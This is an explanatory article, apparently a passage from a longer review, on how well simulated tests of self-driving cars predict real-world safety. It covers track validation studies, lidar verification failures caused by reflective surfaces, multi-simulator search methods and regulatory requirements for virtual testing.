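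The paper reports that 62.5% of unsafe simulated cases were unsafe on the track and 93.3% of safe ones stayed safe. These are percentages of runs rather than cases (5 of 8 and 14 of 15). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%. Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty about other simulated failures, because all eight runs of unsafe cases came from two similar test cases.

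The difference between the two groups is better supported. If the simulated and real results were unrelated, there would be a less than 1% chance that five or more of the six unsafe runs would be among the eight runs of F1 and F2. Choosing cases by simulation also saved track time. If 2% of random cases were unsafe on the track too, there would be about a 63% chance that 23 random runs would all be safe.

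But the simulated margin was a poor predictor of the margin on the track. M3 looked safer in simulation than S1, yet its first track run was a near miss at 1.94 m. S1, which the researchers had chosen as a robustly safe case, once came within 29 cm of a violation.

### Where the track and the simulator parted

Some of the mismatch came from the hand-triggered dummy, not the simulator. To separate the two sources of error, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position records and worked out when the dummy had actually moved. They then used that timing to simulate each run five times.

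The Skorokhod distance between the car's real and simulated paths measures their worst deviation in space or time. A path that is 1 m off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart on average. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope.

A guaranteed limit on this distance would let engineers transfer a proof from the simulator to the car, much as the limit δ would let them transfer one from a surrogate to a simulator. The researchers conclude that their simulator isn't accurate enough for this, because the deviations are so large and the safety distance is only 2.5 m.

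Apollo's recorded data also suggested why the six unsafe track runs went wrong. In the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. An analysis of the sensors and perception network alone would therefore have explained only one of the six.

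### A verified car among shiny surfaces

*Case Study* gives the clearest example of false confidence after a proof. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues verified a small racing car and then drove it. A neural network steered the car through corridors with right-angled corners at up to about 2.4 m/s, with a lidar as the only sensor.

The lidar model is plain geometry. For a beam that hits a wall, the reading is

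r = d / cos φ

where d is the car's distance from the wall and φ is the angle between the beam and the shortest line to the wall. With the wall 1 m away, a beam at 75 degrees reads 3.86 m. If the car turns by one degree, the same beam may read 4.13 m, whereas a beam pointing straight at the wall changes by less than a millimetre. Small uncertainties in heading therefore produce large ones in the glancing beams. Near a corner, the analysis may also have to consider two different walls for the same beam.

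A full scan has 1,081 beams, far more than the verification tool, Verisig, could handle. It could handle 21 beams. In one case it nearly completed a proof with 41, but two of the proof's 100 parts didn't finish within a day.

The researchers trained twelve controllers that used 21 beams. For each, they tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide stays at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds. They divided the strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide and split a piece further if the proof failed on it. The proof succeeded for seven controllers. For one of them, it took an average of 79 minutes for each of the 40 pieces, or about 53 hours of computation.

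Then they drove every controller ten times in a real corridor with the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with all of them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, a weaker condition than the one in the proof.

| Controllers with 21 beams | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Five proved safe with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
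| Two proved safe with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Four not proved within the time limit | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| One on which the tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Even with the surfaces covered, the verified controllers hit a wall in 6 of 70 runs, so 91% of their runs were safe, compared with 90% for the unverified controllers. The paper describes verification as strongly correlated with safe driving in this setting, but the two rates hardly differ.

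Reflections caused the extra crashes. When a lidar beam bounces off a shiny surface and doesn't return, the lidar records open space in that direction. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a follow-up, gives metallic surfaces as an example and describes the effect as apparent gaps in the surroundings. The geometric model doesn't include these gaps, so the proofs didn't cover them.

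Ivanov and colleagues then imitated the fault in simulation by removing five beams around the corner. The four controllers they tested were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real corridor with exposed surfaces, the same controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The simulator ranked them correctly, but only after the researchers had learned of the fault from tests on the real car. They could not train a controller that tolerated the missing beams.

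Needing narrow pieces may have been a warning that a controller would do badly. A proof needs narrow pieces when small changes in the input greatly alter the steering, and both controllers that needed 0.2 cm pieces did badly. But those two were trained with the DDPG algorithm, while the five that passed with wider pieces were all trained with TD3, so the experiment can't show whether piece width is informative once the training algorithm is known.

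### What the research on the reality gap covers

Reflections and road slopes are only two of many possible differences. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the literature from 2018 to May 2026 and found 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests or try to reduce it. Some parts of a simulation receive far more attention than others. In the table, a study can count in more than one row:

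| Part of the simulation | Studies | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 56 | Road markings look different |
| Lidar alone | 23 | A shiny wall reads as open space |
| Radar alone | 10 | Conditions are less ideal than in the model |
| Several sensors together | 16 | Errors in one sensor don't fit those in another |
| Surrounding traffic | 50 | Other drivers react unrealistically |
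| The vehicle's own motion | 37 | The car turns too sharply on a slope |
| Computer timing | 2 | The software runs on different hardware |

The last row counts only attempts to imitate the computer's speed, so other studies may also address timing. The number is still very small, given that timing can decide whether a car crashes. The braking car that starts at 18 m and 10 m/s would hit the obstacle if the real brakes responded 0.15 seconds later than the simulated ones. By contrast, the wrong shade of grey in a simulated sky might double the image error without affecting whether the car crashes.

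For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to check whether each mismatch changes the car's behaviour, and whether that changes the test result. They don't report how many studies have done this, but they found that 107 studies compare sensor data or perception results, while only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three studies include measurements of sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes together.

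The survey therefore gives no overall figure for the share of simulated crashes that recur on real vehicles. It recommends shared collections of paired runs, one simulated and one real, that count false alarms and false confidence separately. The Fremont tests are a small example. Other collections will be hard to assemble from published work, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

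### Crashes that don't repeat

A simulated crash may also fail to recur in the simulator itself. When the track runs were simulated repeatedly under identical conditions, the car's paths differed by an average Skorokhod distance of 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator, LGSVL, is deterministic, so Fremont and colleagues attribute the variation to Apollo or to its connection with LGSVL. That connection doesn't keep the two programs synchronized. If a sensor reading reaches Apollo slightly late, the car brakes slightly late and the rest of its path changes.

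Variation between runs makes failures harder to find. Suppose a test case leads to a crash in 30% of its runs. An engineer who repeats it once after a crash has a 70% chance of seeing no crash and might dismiss the failure as a fluke. With five repeats, the chance of seeing no crash falls to about 17%. Variation can also mislead an optimiser, which may select a case because one run happened to have low robustness, then waste its next runs on similar but harmless cases.

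Instability in the simulator also complicates comparisons with the real car. If the car crashes in simulation but drives safely on the track, the simulated crash may be a false alarm, or the simulator might have produced a safe run on the next attempt. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat instability as separate from the reality gap. Repeating the simulation shows how much its results vary, but it can't reveal an error that is the same in every run, such as a reflection missing from the simulated scene.

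Fremont and colleagues suggest preferring cases with little variation for track tests, since these are more likely to recur. Cases with a lot of variation also deserve attention because they may show that the driving software is overly sensitive to small changes.

Unpredictable delays also complicate reachability analysis, which would have to include the delay as another uncertain quantity. This would make the reachable sets larger.

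### Using a fast simulator and a detailed one

Engineers can study disagreement between test environments more cheaply by comparing two simulators than by testing a real vehicle. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired a simple simulator with a detailed one for each of two driving systems. The simple simulators give the software the true positions of nearby objects and use basic equations of motion. The detailed ones, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, have more realistic physics, and in CARLA the software also has to detect obstacles with a simulated lidar. The simple simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

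In 592 scenarios, a simple simulator and a detailed one produced the same result 78.5% of the time for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe runs, since a failure occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The published precision and recall figures imply that labeling every scenario safe would have matched the detailed simulators more often than the simple ones did.

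The paper's text describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

SimFusion tries to predict the disagreements. It trains a classifier on scenarios that have run in both simulators, using inputs such as the speed of the car and the pedestrian. During a search, it runs a new scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier is confident that the two would agree, and otherwise in the detailed one. The table shows the average number of failures per search, after confirmation in the detailed simulator:

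| Scenario | Simple only | Detailed only | Learned surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Slower car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and needed 31% fewer runs of that simulator. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate method.

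The classifier seems to account for the smaller part of SimFusion's gains, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the gains to it. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random, without the classifier, was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. On the motorway, the random version would therefore have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

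The method also missed failures. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the motorway scenarios failed. A pass in the simple simulator can therefore guide a search, but it doesn't show that a scenario is safe.

The researchers didn't test on a real vehicle, although both driving systems run on research cars. A confirmed failure is one that occurs in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, and either could have the same error as the simpler simulator it was paired with. The researchers also reran scenarios that gave inconsistent results, and saw little sign of instability in early tests.

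### How far to rely on simulation

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, share the doubts of Corso and colleagues about formal verification, and consider it virtually impossible for a complete driving system. The alternative is testing, but the most critical situations are nearly impossible to stage on public roads, so they test in simulation. Their tests exposed accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open-source driving systems, including Apollo and Autoware.

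They also require every test to start from a state in which at least one safe course of action exists. This excludes unavoidable crashes, which would recur on a test track but still waste the engineers' time.

Testers with access to a track can also expose a false alarm fairly quickly. Each run at GoMentum took 10 to 15 minutes once the equipment was in place. The search would be worthwhile even if most simulated failures were false alarms, as long as the rest were serious faults that nobody would have thought to test.

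The argument against relying on simulation applies to tests the vehicle passes. Thousands of passes in the same simulator aren't independent evidence of safety, because they all share the simulator's mistakes. For example, a million simulated laps through corridors with perfect lidar would not have revealed the danger of a shiny wall.

A proof has the same weakness, and no number of safe track runs can confirm the proof. The engineer has to show that the model's assumptions hold for the vehicle, for instance by measuring how often lidar beams go missing where it will drive. The evidence from the track and the corridor supports using simulation to find failures, but gives little support for using it alone to declare a vehicle safe.

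### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence, but they also want evidence about the simulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to its text, the regulation must set criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". A virtual toolchain is the set of simulation models and programs that produced the results. Part of the annex on compliance sets out "principles for credibility assessment" of these tools, including requirements for how manufacturers document them. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which support a driver who remains responsible, has an annex on the same subject.

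The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, says that systems must be tested virtually, on a track and in the real world. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and keep monitoring its vehicles in service. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

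UN guidelines on validation recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers still have to turn such recommendations into measurable limits, such as how large a mismatch is acceptable for a particular safety claim.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets out a more concrete procedure in its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). A manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then uses the simulation to predict the car's results across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP picks some of these conditions at random and tests a real car under them, so the manufacturer can't limit the comparison to conditions where its simulation works well. If one prediction in ten were wrong, ten random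 checks would expose at least one error about 65% of the time.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that Euro NCAP's procedure allows the simulation to assume idealised perception. A good match between simulated and physical tests can therefore support the predicted ratings without showing that the car's cameras would detect a pedestrian in fog or at dusk.
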